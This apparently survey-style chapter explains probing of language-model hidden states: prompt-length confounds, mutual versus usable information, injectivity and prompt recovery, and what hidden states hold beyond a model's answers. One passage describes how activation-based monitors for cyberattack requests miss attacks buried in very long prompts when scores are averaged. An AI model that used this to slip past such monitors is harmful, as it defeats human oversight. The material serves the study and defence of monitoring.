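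Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with both codes. In ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's hidden state doesn't yet depend on its context, the online code needed 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, and the variational code gave a similar result. Accuracy alone would suggest that the hidden states encode the random tags better, because the probe got 96.3% of them right and only 93.7% of the real ones. Across ten versions of the probe on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their description length was never shorter. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's next layer, an MLP probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

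Description length still depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data, so it doesn't measure mutual information, which is defined without any limit on the decoder. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, point out that a probe's loss also varies with the complexity and scale of the property it predicts. A lower loss on one property than on another therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contain more information about the first.

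### When prompt length passes for knowledge

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise, but not whether it relies on a clue that correlates with the real labels. Prompt length is often such a clue. In Di Cicco's experiment, a classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt predicted whether the program would pass with an AUC of 0.657, perhaps because harder tasks tend to have longer or shorter descriptions than easy ones. A probe can also use prompt length if the hidden state reflects it.

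To remove this clue, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, predicting it from prompt length, and kept only what was left over:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + cⱼ × length)

If the line predicts 4.0 for a 700-token prompt whose actual value is 4.2, the probe receives the difference, 0.2. The lines were fitted only on the training tasks, and a new probe was then trained on the corrected states.

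| What the classifier receives | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Out of 100 pairs of one success and one failure, the probe ranks about 88 correctly with the full hidden state and 84 with length removed. Length alone scores 0.657, which is 0.157 above chance, but removing it lowers the probe's score by only 0.039, so most of the probe's success doesn't depend on length. The correction removes only straight-line effects of length. Curved effects are unlikely to explain the rest, because three more flexible classifiers given only the length scored no higher than 0.657.

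Other clues could explain part of the 0.842. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco reports no baseline for difficulty. A probe that detected hard-looking tasks would predict many failures, even if the model had not begun to work out a solution. The model also had to stop after 1,024 tokens, so some of its programs may have failed because they were too long to finish. The result shows that, in one 4-billion-parameter model, the last-token state helps predict success before the model has written anything.

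Experimenters can also introduce length by accident when they average hidden states. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes what happens with pairs of texts that differ only in the last token, such as a claim followed by "Yes" and the same claim followed by "No". No token can attend to later ones, so all hidden states before the last are identical in the two texts. If the experimenter averages over all L tokens and subtracts one average from the other, the identical states cancel, leaving

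(h_Yes − h_No) / L

The average for a 40-token text is a quarter as large as for a 10-token text with the same final states. A probe using these averages called 66% of one set of short claims true, compared with 55% when it used only the last token.

### From short prompts to long ones

Most probes are trained on short prompts, because these are easy to produce and control. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested whether such probes still work on very long ones. Their probes used the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attack prompts used for training had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, the researchers surrounded short requests with code, and the resulting harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They placed the harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or just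 before the last block of code.

The probes in this comparison differ mainly in how they combine the hidden states of many tokens into one score.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weighted average over all tokens) | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax (highest token scores) | 0.4% | 7.76% |
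| Rolling attention (highest average in a ten-token window) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The first two probes missed only 13.69% and 9.98% of short attacks. They failed on long prompts because they average scores across all tokens. If each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −0.1, the average is 2.45 in a prompt of 100 tokens but −0.10 in one of 900,000, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

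An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but its weights must add up to one. If it weights each harmful token 148 times as heavily as an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens get 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 1% in the long one.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. If one ordinary token in a million exceeded the threshold at random, a 1,000-token prompt would set off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt would set one off 59% of the time. One version of MultiMax, which adds up 20 separately learned maximum scores, flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

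As a compromise, rolling attention takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, so that a single odd token counts for less, and then uses the highest of these averages. The idea of taking the maximum over windows comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). In an automated search, an AI system that writes and improves programs found another design that also relies on extreme values. That design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts.

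The two linear probes in the table use the same weights, trained on short prompts, and differ only in how they combine the tokens' scores. Replacing the average cut the misses on very long prompts from 99.13% to 1.73% but caused more false alarms. So the hidden states of the harmful tokens still carried a usable signal that averaging had hidden. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the hidden states of such prompts don't fit in the chips' memory.

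Kramár and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a last-token probe, but there are reasons to expect that one would have trouble too. In the baker prompt, the question comes last, so the model has to bring the relevant information together at the final token. If a long stretch of code follows a request, the final token may be a closing bracket, and predicting the next token may require little information about the request. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that any single hidden state holds only a compressed and filtered version of the text before it, and that combining several hidden states can recover information that no single one keeps.

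However, reading more tokens isn't always better. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that a probe fitted to last-token states got worse when it scored every token and took the maximum. The paper notes that a probe fitted to all tokens might have done better, so a probe should be trained on the kind of token it will read.

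*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) tested a probe on number sequences shorter and longer than the 10 to 20 values it had trained on. The probe still worked, though its error ranges became slightly less reliable further from the training lengths. Complex prompts differ from simple ones in more than length, but this test kept the task the same and used sequences of modest length.

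*How Much is Left?* (2026) also tested probes on different tasks from those they were trained on. The probes predicted how much text a model had left to write, and a probe succeeded if it was more accurate than always guessing the new dataset's median. Probes trained on natural language succeeded on artificial tasks, such as counting, in 10 of 18 cases, but probes trained on artificial tasks failed on natural language in all 22 cases. This suggests that probes trained on artificial key-and-word lists may not work well on ordinary prompts.

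A probe may also keep ranking prompts well while its yes-or-no decisions go wrong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one collection of prompts didn't carry over to another. On a new collection, its probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Frozen and refitted probes

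An experimenter who moves from short prompts to long ones can keep the old probe or train a new one. A frozen probe, trained once and then left unchanged, tests whether the property still has the same form in the hidden states. A refitted probe, trained anew in each condition, tests whether a probe of this kind can find the property there at all. The two can give different results:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
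|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The property has kept a similar form |
| Fails | Works | The property is still decodable, but in a different form |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a probe of this kind can't use its new form |
| Works | Fails | The new condition offers too few training examples |

Ravulapalli and Chadha used both kinds of probe on the key-and-word task while a model underwent further training on programming. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. The frozen probe alone would have made the loss look about twice as large. Even the refitted probes' drop doesn't by itself prove that the model held less information, since the information may have become harder for a linear probe to use.

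Sometimes refitting a probe makes little difference. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, further training of the model turned the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by as much as 35 degrees, yet the frozen probe still ranked requests about as well as before. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) moved a probe from one set of four-option questions to a harder one. On DeepSeek-R1, the probe scored 67.77% without retraining and 67.78% after further training on the new questions. But that training used only 19 questions, so it could hardly have changed the probe much.

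A frozen probe's scores can reverse within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" and measured the difference between the probe's scores for the true and the false answer. The true answers scored higher when there was no earlier conversation, but the false answers scored higher after a message declaring "opposite day" and two examples of false answers.

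The probe might have detected the expected answer rather than the true one, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to its training. They then tested the new probe on a conversation about whether the model was conscious. Its scores remained fairly stable on basic science questions but reversed again on questions about consciousness, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The model's own answers shifted in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. Science-fiction stories changed the probe's scores much less, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the role the model plays in a conversation matters more than the topic.

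The information can still be present when a probe's score reverses. If a probe ranks nearly every false answer above the true one, swapping its labels makes it accurate again, but someone using it as a lie detector would have to know when to swap them. Refitting the probe at each turn could show whether true and false answers are still separable, but not whether a probe trained at the start of the conversation is still reliable.

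An experimenter would therefore want both kinds of probe to find out what happens to the baker's task as a list grows from four pairs to eight. The refitted probes should have the same number of training prompts in each condition, or longer lists might look harder only because their probes had less training data. Each refitted probe also needs its own controls, since longer prompts may contain shortcuts that short ones don't.

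## How much of a prompt can be recovered from the hidden states?

If a probe fails on long prompts even after refitting, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that the probe can't use. To tell which has happened, we need a measure of information that doesn't depend on the choice of probe.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the right word Y and a hidden state R, it is

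I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the word before we look at the hidden state, and H(Y | R) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. In the baker prompt, four words are equally likely, so H(Y) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the hidden state always settles which word is right, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. If it only narrows the choice to two equally likely words, the mutual information is 1 bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

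Processing can't increase mutual information, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. The model computes the hidden state from the prompt and the answer from the hidden state, so

I(Y; answer) ≤ I(Y; hidden state) ≤ I(Y; prompt)

A probe computes its prediction from the hidden state, so if the prediction carries 1 bit of information about the right word, the hidden state must carry at least 1 bit.

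Mutual information is hard to compute directly, because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers and every prompt may produce a different one. Fano's inequality offers a way around this, since it turns an error rate into a lower bound. If M answers are equally likely and the guess is wrong with probability e, then

I ≥ log M − h(e) − e log(M − 1)

where h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e). The starting uncertainty is log M, and the other two terms are the most that can remain after seeing the guess. We may not know whether the guess is right, which accounts for at most h(e). If it is wrong, as happens in a share e of cases, the right answer could be any of the other M − 1.

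The table shows this calculation for two accuracies from a key-and-word experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), which used about 50 possible words. All entries below the error-rate row are in nats.

| | Probe | Model's preferred word |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.739 | 0.255 |
| Error rate e | 0.261 | 0.745 |
| log 50 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| h(e) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
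| e log 49 | 1.02 | 2.90 |
| Lower bound | 2.32 | 0.44 |

Karim and colleagues give 0.45 for the model, a negligible difference. They treat the probe's 2.32 nats as a rough guide rather than a formal bound because they tested the probe only on prompts where the model had chosen a wrong word, and on those prompts the 50 words may no longer be equally likely to be right.

A low value of Fano's bound doesn't show that a model's answers carry little information. A model that always answers with the word after the right one in a fixed list of 50 is never right, so the bound is only 3.91 − 3.89 = 0.02 nats. But its answers carry the full 3.91 nats, because anyone who noticed the pattern could work out the right word every time. The bound is exact only if the error rate is the same for every answer and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong words. To prove that a hidden state carries more information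 than the model's answers, an experimenter would therefore need to look at which mistakes the model makes, as well as how many.

### Do different prompts ever share a hidden state?

A hidden state can lose information about the prompt only if two or more prompts lead to the same state. It might seem that this must happen often, since a model squeezes a text of any length into a last-token state of fixed size. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under certain conditions it almost never does. A function is injective if it gives different outputs for different inputs, and their theorem concerns the function from a prompt to its last-token state at the top layer. It has four main conditions:

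- The model is a transformer in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- All its components are real-analytic, which means that around every point a power series describes them exactly. This includes common activation functions such as GELU, but not rounding.
- Its starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
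- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, all possible prompts have different last-token states with probability one. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take two different prompts, s and s′, and let d(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states when the model has weights θ. The prompts collide wherever d(θ) = 0.
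2. Because d is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at −1 and 1, so a number drawn at random from the range between −2 and 2 has no chance of hitting either point exactly.
3. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out that d is zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token's own numbers straight through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first token that differs.
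4. A training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without. The trained weights therefore also miss the collisions with probability one.
5. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets with no volume still have no volume when put together.

Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a small change to the proof that extends the result to the model's output probabilities, so in principle the next-token probabilities also identify the whole prompt.

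The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the hidden states are. Two states that differ only in the thirtieth decimal place count as different, although no ordinary computer would store the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances in real models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance rose with prompt length at first and then levelled off, so longer prompts were no harder to tell apart.

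They also took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs. The prompts tested are still only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and most of the sampled ones were ordinary text, which is a less demanding test than prompts chosen to be hard to tell apart.

### When rounding makes two prompts look the same

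*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of prompts that are identical except that one repeats the final token one more time. It proves that the two prompts' last-token states become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, provided that the model's information about position fades with distance.

A simplified attention head shows why. Suppose it takes a plain average over one token with value 0 and n tokens with value 1, which gives n/(n + 1). With five and six ones, the averages are 0.833 and 0.857. With 50 and 51 ones, they are 0.9804 and 0.9808. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bf16, in which values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. In this format, 0.833 and 0.857 remain different, but 0.9804 and 0.9808 both become 251/256, so the head's output is the same for 50 ones as for 51.

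Barbero and colleagues compared Gemma 7B's last-token states for pairs of prompts that asked how many 1s a string contained, where one string had an extra 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the states was already close to the limit of the model's numerical precision. When the digits varied, this happened at longer lengths. In a similar task, copying a long string of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

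This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, because a distance can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. But once a computer rounds the numbers, the states can become identical, and the last-token state then no longer contains the information that distinguished the prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models whose weights had been rounded to four or eight bits, but rounding the weights is different from rounding the hidden states, and their test prompts were not long strings of one repeated token.

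Rounding also sets a hard limit on how much a single hidden state can hold. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) states that a state of q bits can encode at most q / log₂ N independent symbols from an alphabet of N. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates the limit for a list of 2,048 16-bit numbers, the size used in the smallest Llama models. The list holds 32,768 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the list has room for roughly 1,931 tokens.

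There are thus more possible 2,000-token prompts than possible last-token states of that size, so some prompts must share a state. Most possible prompts are random strings that nobody would write. Ordinary text is far more predictable and needs fewer bits per token, so the limit is higher for ordinary prompts. The limit also applies only to a single state, since the hidden states at all positions can together hold more information as the prompt gets longer.

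### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

If every prompt has its own hidden states, the text should be recoverable from them. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SIPIT that recovers it using the model's weights and the hidden states of one layer at every position. Each hidden state depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so once the earlier tokens are known, only the current one remains to be found.

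In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". Each hidden state is a single made-up number to keep the example short.

| Position | Observed state | States the model gives for each guess | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | a: 0.7, b: 0.2, c: 0.5 | a |
| 2 | 0.9 | a a: 0.1, a b: 0.9, a c: 0.4 | b |

At the first position, SIPIT runs the model on each token until one reproduces the observed state. It keeps that token, a, and tries each token after it at the second position. This takes at most 3 + 3 = 6 guesses, while there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible prompts. The difference grows quickly with prompt length. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million guesses, compared with roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

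SIPIT usually needs far fewer guesses than the maximum, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random tokens, so recovery didn't depend on the text making sense. SIPIT also finds the right token from an inexact hidden state, as long as the error is less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens.

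Słowikowski and Majewski (July 2026) tested a different search method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. For each position, the method starts with an arbitrary list of numbers in place of the unknown token and adjusts it step by step until the model produces nearly the observed hidden state. It then looks up the real tokens nearest to the result, runs the model on them one by one, starting with the closest, and keeps the first that reproduces the state.

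On 10-token prompts to GPT-2 Small, this method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position. With 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Its mistakes were mostly on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The lists of numbers for these tokens lie close together, so a small error can lead to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms, which are often the sensitive parts of a text, were easier to recover.

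The method can also show when a recovery has failed. Once a recovered token is wrong, the model's hidden states at later positions no longer match the original ones, and by the end of the prompt the accumulated mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery.

For comparison, Słowikowski and Majewski ran SIPIT on 100 prompts of the same kind. SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times as fast as their own method, which recovered 73% with the smaller budget and 96% with the larger one. Since the hidden states were the same each time, the smaller budget's failures were not caused by lost information. A failed reconstruction may only mean that the search was not good enough.

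### Why mutual information need not fall as prompts grow

Suppose that different prompts always give different last-token states. The state then determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the right word. Knowing the state leaves no uncertainty about the word, so H(Y | R) is zero and the mutual information between the state and the word equals H(Y). For the baker prompt, this is 2 bits, whether the filler has 64 tokens or 64,000. The mutual information between the state and the whole prompt even grows with length, because a longer text has more entropy.

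An argument by Karim and colleagues suggests the opposite. They describe information about the right word as passing through a chain of states, each computed only from the one before. If every step passes on at most a fraction α of the information, at most αᵏ is left after k steps, which is under 8% for α = 0.99 and k = 256. But the final token of a prompt can attend directly to the line where the baker's task appears, so it doesn't have to receive the task through such a chain. If we treat all the stored hidden states together as a single state in the chain, each step keeps everything from the step before, so α can be 1 and the bound no longer implies any loss.

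So apart from the effects of rounding, mutual information can't explain why a model or a probe does worse on longer prompts. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew a similar conclusion about probing five years before the injectivity proof. They set rounding aside and assumed that every hidden state is unique to its sentence and position, which implies that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about the language but nothing about BERT.

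They also argued that experimenters who want to estimate mutual information should use the best probe they can train, however complex. A probe's cross-entropy loss on new data gives a lower bound:

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − loss

The lower the loss, the closer the bound is to the true value. Hewitt and Liang ask whether a hidden state encodes a property or the probe has learned the task. On this view, the distinction makes no difference, because a probe can only learn the task if the state contains the information it needs.

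Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show the limits of using probes to estimate mutual information. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from either BERT's hidden states or fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT's state identifies both the word and its context, so it must contain at least as much information about the part of speech as the word alone. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher than the one for fastText in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. They concluded that researchers should measure how easy information is to extract, and named the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible first attempt.

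### Usable information

Mutual information allows for a decoder with unlimited computing power, and this can make it a poor description of what anyone can learn in practice. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because a powerful enough computer could break the code, but someone without the key learns almost nothing from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore restrict the decoder to a chosen family F, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any decoder f in the family can reach:

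H_F(Y | R) = min over f in F of the average of −log f(Y | R)

Usable information is the improvement over the best decoder in the family that doesn't see the hidden state:

I_F(R → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | R)

For the four-word baker prompt, the best decoder without the hidden state has a loss of 1.39 nats. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.49 nats, the usable information for linear probes is 1.39 − 0.49 = 0.90 nats. If F contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

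A smaller version of the baker prompt shows how far the two measures can differ. It has only a clerk and a baker, one of whom paints while the other measures. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is +1 if the baker measures and −1 if the baker paints. The second is +1 if the question asks about the baker and −1 if it asks about the clerk.

| Baker's task | Question about | Hidden state | Right word | Product |
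|---|---|---|---|---|
| measure | baker | (+1, +1) | measure | +1 |
| measure | clerk | (+1, −1) | paint | −1 |
| paint | baker | (−1, +1) | paint | −1 |
| paint | clerk | (−1, −1) | measure | +1 |

The two numbers together determine the right word, so if the four cases are equally common, the mutual information is 1 bit. But each number alone gives no information about the word, and a linear probe gets its lowest average loss by giving both words a probability of 0.5. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 for "measure" and −1 for "paint". A linear probe can read the word from this product, so the usable information is now 1 bit.

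The layer has increased usable information without increasing mutual information. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use (*Data Checklist*, 2024). A hidden state can also have high mutual information with a property but little usable information about it, if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form (*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, 2026).

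Usable information is also easier to estimate. For decoder families of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. More complex families generally need more examples, which is consistent with the trouble Pimentel and colleagues had with large probes. However, the amount of usable information in a hidden state depends on the decoder family, so a claim that it falls with prompt length is incomplete unless the family is specified.

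### Recovering a text from its last token alone

SIPIT and the gradient method had the hidden states at every position. The model predicts its next token from the last-token state alone, so it is worth asking how much of the text can be read from that one state. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested this with trained decoders:

1. Freeze a language model, run it on a text, and keep only the last-token state at the top layer.
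2. Train a linear layer that turns this state into a separate input for each position in the text.
3. Train a second network, the decoder, to predict every token of the text from these inputs.
4. Count how many tokens the decoder gets right on new texts.

The texts came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Badger limited computing to roughly 96 hours on a V100, an older AI chip. The table gives the share of tokens that the decoder recovered.

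| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| BERT large, mathematical texts | 72.3% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 9.6% |

The share of tokens recovered falls steeply with length, but the number rises. For Llama, the decoder recovers about 6 of 16 tokens, 7 of 64, 15 of 256 and 27 of 512. Much of this rise probably comes from guessing, since a decoder that always predicted a very common token, such as a comma, would get a few per cent right in a text of any length. Predictability also seems to matter, because the decoder recovered nearly twice as many tokens from the mathematical texts, which are less varied than general web text.

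Badger applied the same method to smaller models with random weights to see how much the decoder could recover from an encoder that had learned nothing. The decoder recovered 4.67% of tokens from 512-token texts. After training on next-token prediction, the same models reached only 5.01% and 5.48%. Llama's 5.3% is in the same range, but Llama uses a different vocabulary, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

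Counting correct tokens ignores cases where the decoder gives the right token a high probability but ranks another one first. Badger therefore also reports an entropy ratio:

entropy ratio = 1 − (decoder's loss) / (loss of a uniform guess)

The ratio is 1 for a perfect decoder, which has a loss of zero, and 0 for a decoder that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With the vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens that Badger used for the smaller models, a uniform guess has a loss of 9.03 nats per token. The decoder's loss was 6.643 in one model with random weights, which gives a ratio of 1 − 6.643/9.03 = 0.264, and 5.937 in a model with a different design, which gives 0.343.

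Because some tokens are much more common than others, a decoder can do far better than a uniform guess without using the hidden state, so a ratio of about 0.3 doesn't mean that it has recovered 30% of the text's information. The untrained models are a more useful baseline. Training raised the ratio only slightly, from 0.264 to 0.31 in one design and from 0.343 to 0.356 in the other.

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the ratio fell from 0.665 at 16 tokens to 0.490 at 64, 0.434 at 256 and 0.419 at 512. All of these are above 0.34, but Llama's floor may be higher because its vocabulary is much larger. A loss of 7 nats per token gives a ratio of 0.22 if the uniform-guess loss is 9.03, but 0.40 if it is 11.76, as it is for Llama's 128,256-token vocabulary. Without results for an untrained Llama, it is hard to say how much of the 0.419 reflects the text. The drop from 16 to 64 tokens is much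 clearer than the drop from 256 to 512.

A hidden state has room for more text than these low scores suggest. Badger also trained encoders and decoders together to rebuild 256-token texts, and got 95.4% of tokens right with one design and 99.6% with the other. The encoder still had to fit the whole text into one state, but it was now trained to do so in a form the decoder could read. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* adjusted a single input vector until a frozen language model could reproduce a given text from it, which worked for up to 1,568 tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that this capacity depends on the frozen model that reproduces the text. These experiments don't show what a last-token state holds after ordinary reading, because they optimised the vectors for reconstruction.

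### Why one method recovers everything and another almost nothing

Nikolaou and colleagues describe language models as lossless, while Badger says they retain "not very much" of their input. These claims are compatible because they concern different quantities. Badger accepts that a model almost certainly gives a different output for every text in a finite collection, but he calls a model invertible only if someone can find a way to reverse it with a feasible amount of computation. His experiments therefore estimate usable information for decoders of a certain size and amount of training, whereas the injectivity theorem concerns mutual information.

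Hidden states can uniquely identify a prompt even when a decoder recovers little of it. One of Badger's two models with random weights was a transformer, so the theorem covers it, and its last-token states identify the prompt as uniquely as a trained transformer's do. Yet the decoder recovered less than 5% of the tokens.

How much can be recovered also depends on the number of hidden states available. SIPIT recovered every token of 20-token prompts using 20 hidden states, while Badger's decoder recovered about a third of the tokens in 16-token texts using one. At each position, SIPIT has to find only one token, and the hidden state there starts out as the list of numbers that represents that token. SIPIT would therefore succeed even if the last token's state contained nothing about earlier tokens. It can also check each guess by running the model, which Badger's decoder can't do.

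In principle, someone could also recover the prompt from the last-token state alone, by running the model on every possible prompt until one produced the same state. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, that would take up to 10⁹⁴ runs. Nikolaou and colleagues leave the search for an efficient method to future work. Until someone finds one, the last-token state identifies the prompt, but nobody can recover most of the text from it.

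Numerical precision probably explains little of Badger's results. Sixteen tokens from Llama's vocabulary take at most 272 bits, and a state of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each has 32,768. Precision matters more for prompts like the long strings of ones, where rounding may erase the difference between two states. But a difference can survive rounding and still be too small to help a decoder. SIPIT compares an observed state with the exact state for each guess, so even a tiny difference is enough. A trained decoder has to find patterns that hold across many texts, and a small difference is easily lost among the other variation in their states.

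The 5.3% doesn't show that a model has lost nearly everything in a 512-token prompt, because Badger's decoder had to rebuild the whole text, including words that didn't matter for the next token. The web texts also didn't end with a question that called for a particular earlier word. In the baker prompt, the model needs those 2 bits for "measure" at the final colon to predict its answer, but it doesn't need the filler. A probe for the baker's task could therefore succeed on a long prompt even if a decoder could rebuild almost none of the surrounding text.

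## What happens as prompts get longer and the relevant text moves further away?

If a model answers a long version of the baker prompt wrongly, the word "measure" may never have reached its last-token state, or it may have been there and the model still produced another word. Lu and colleagues describe their 2024 experiments as the first to use probes to show a gap between what a model's hidden states contain about a long prompt and what the model answers.

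### Finding the text and writing out the answer

Lu and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model had to find a value among 100 pairs of random identifiers. In the other, it had to answer a question from a prompt containing 30 documents, one of which held the answer. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict from the last token's state where the right pair or document was in the prompt. They trained each probe ten times, tested it on new pairs and documents, and compared the accuracy of the best layer's probe with that of the model's answers.

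For the pairs, probe accuracy rose through the early layers and was almost perfect by layer 13. For the documents, the best probe also beat the model's answers at every position. Text in the middle of the prompt took more layers to locate, and for documents there, the probe's accuracy fell after its peak.

In further tests with 35 to 50 documents, the model answered less accurately at positions where the probe peaked in a later layer. This relationship was statistically significant (p < 0.00005), but it doesn't show that locating the relevant text in a later layer causes wrong answers. Something else about the middle of a prompt could cause both.

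The probe also had a much easier task than the model. The target was at one of 11 positions, so the probe had to supply at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, while the model had to write out a 128-bit value. If a model always found the right pair and copied each of the value's 32 hexadecimal digits correctly 99% of the time, it would get 0.99³², or about 72%, of the values entirely right. Yet anyone who compared a value containing one wrong digit with the list could still identify the pair's position as well as the probe could. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where a document is differs from being able to cite it.

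Choosing the best layer also favours the probe, because the model's answer depends on what reaches the final layer. For documents in the middle, the position became harder to decode after that best layer. Part of the gap may therefore come from information that later layers lost or changed before the model answered.

A fairer test gives the probe and the model the same choice. Villuri and colleagues did this with a puzzle about an ant that moves around a grid. The prompt lists the moves and proposes a final position, and the model has to judge whether the position is right. On short paths, the model's YES-minus-NO margin separated right from wrong positions with a score of 0.59, where chance is 0.5, and a probe scored 0.70. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.54 and 0.58, so there was almost no hidden knowledge to find. They also found that when a model writes a free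 answer, a classifier given only ten features of the visible text can do as well as a probe or better. Researchers disagree about how many reported gaps would remain after such checks. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not.

### When unrelated text follows a fact

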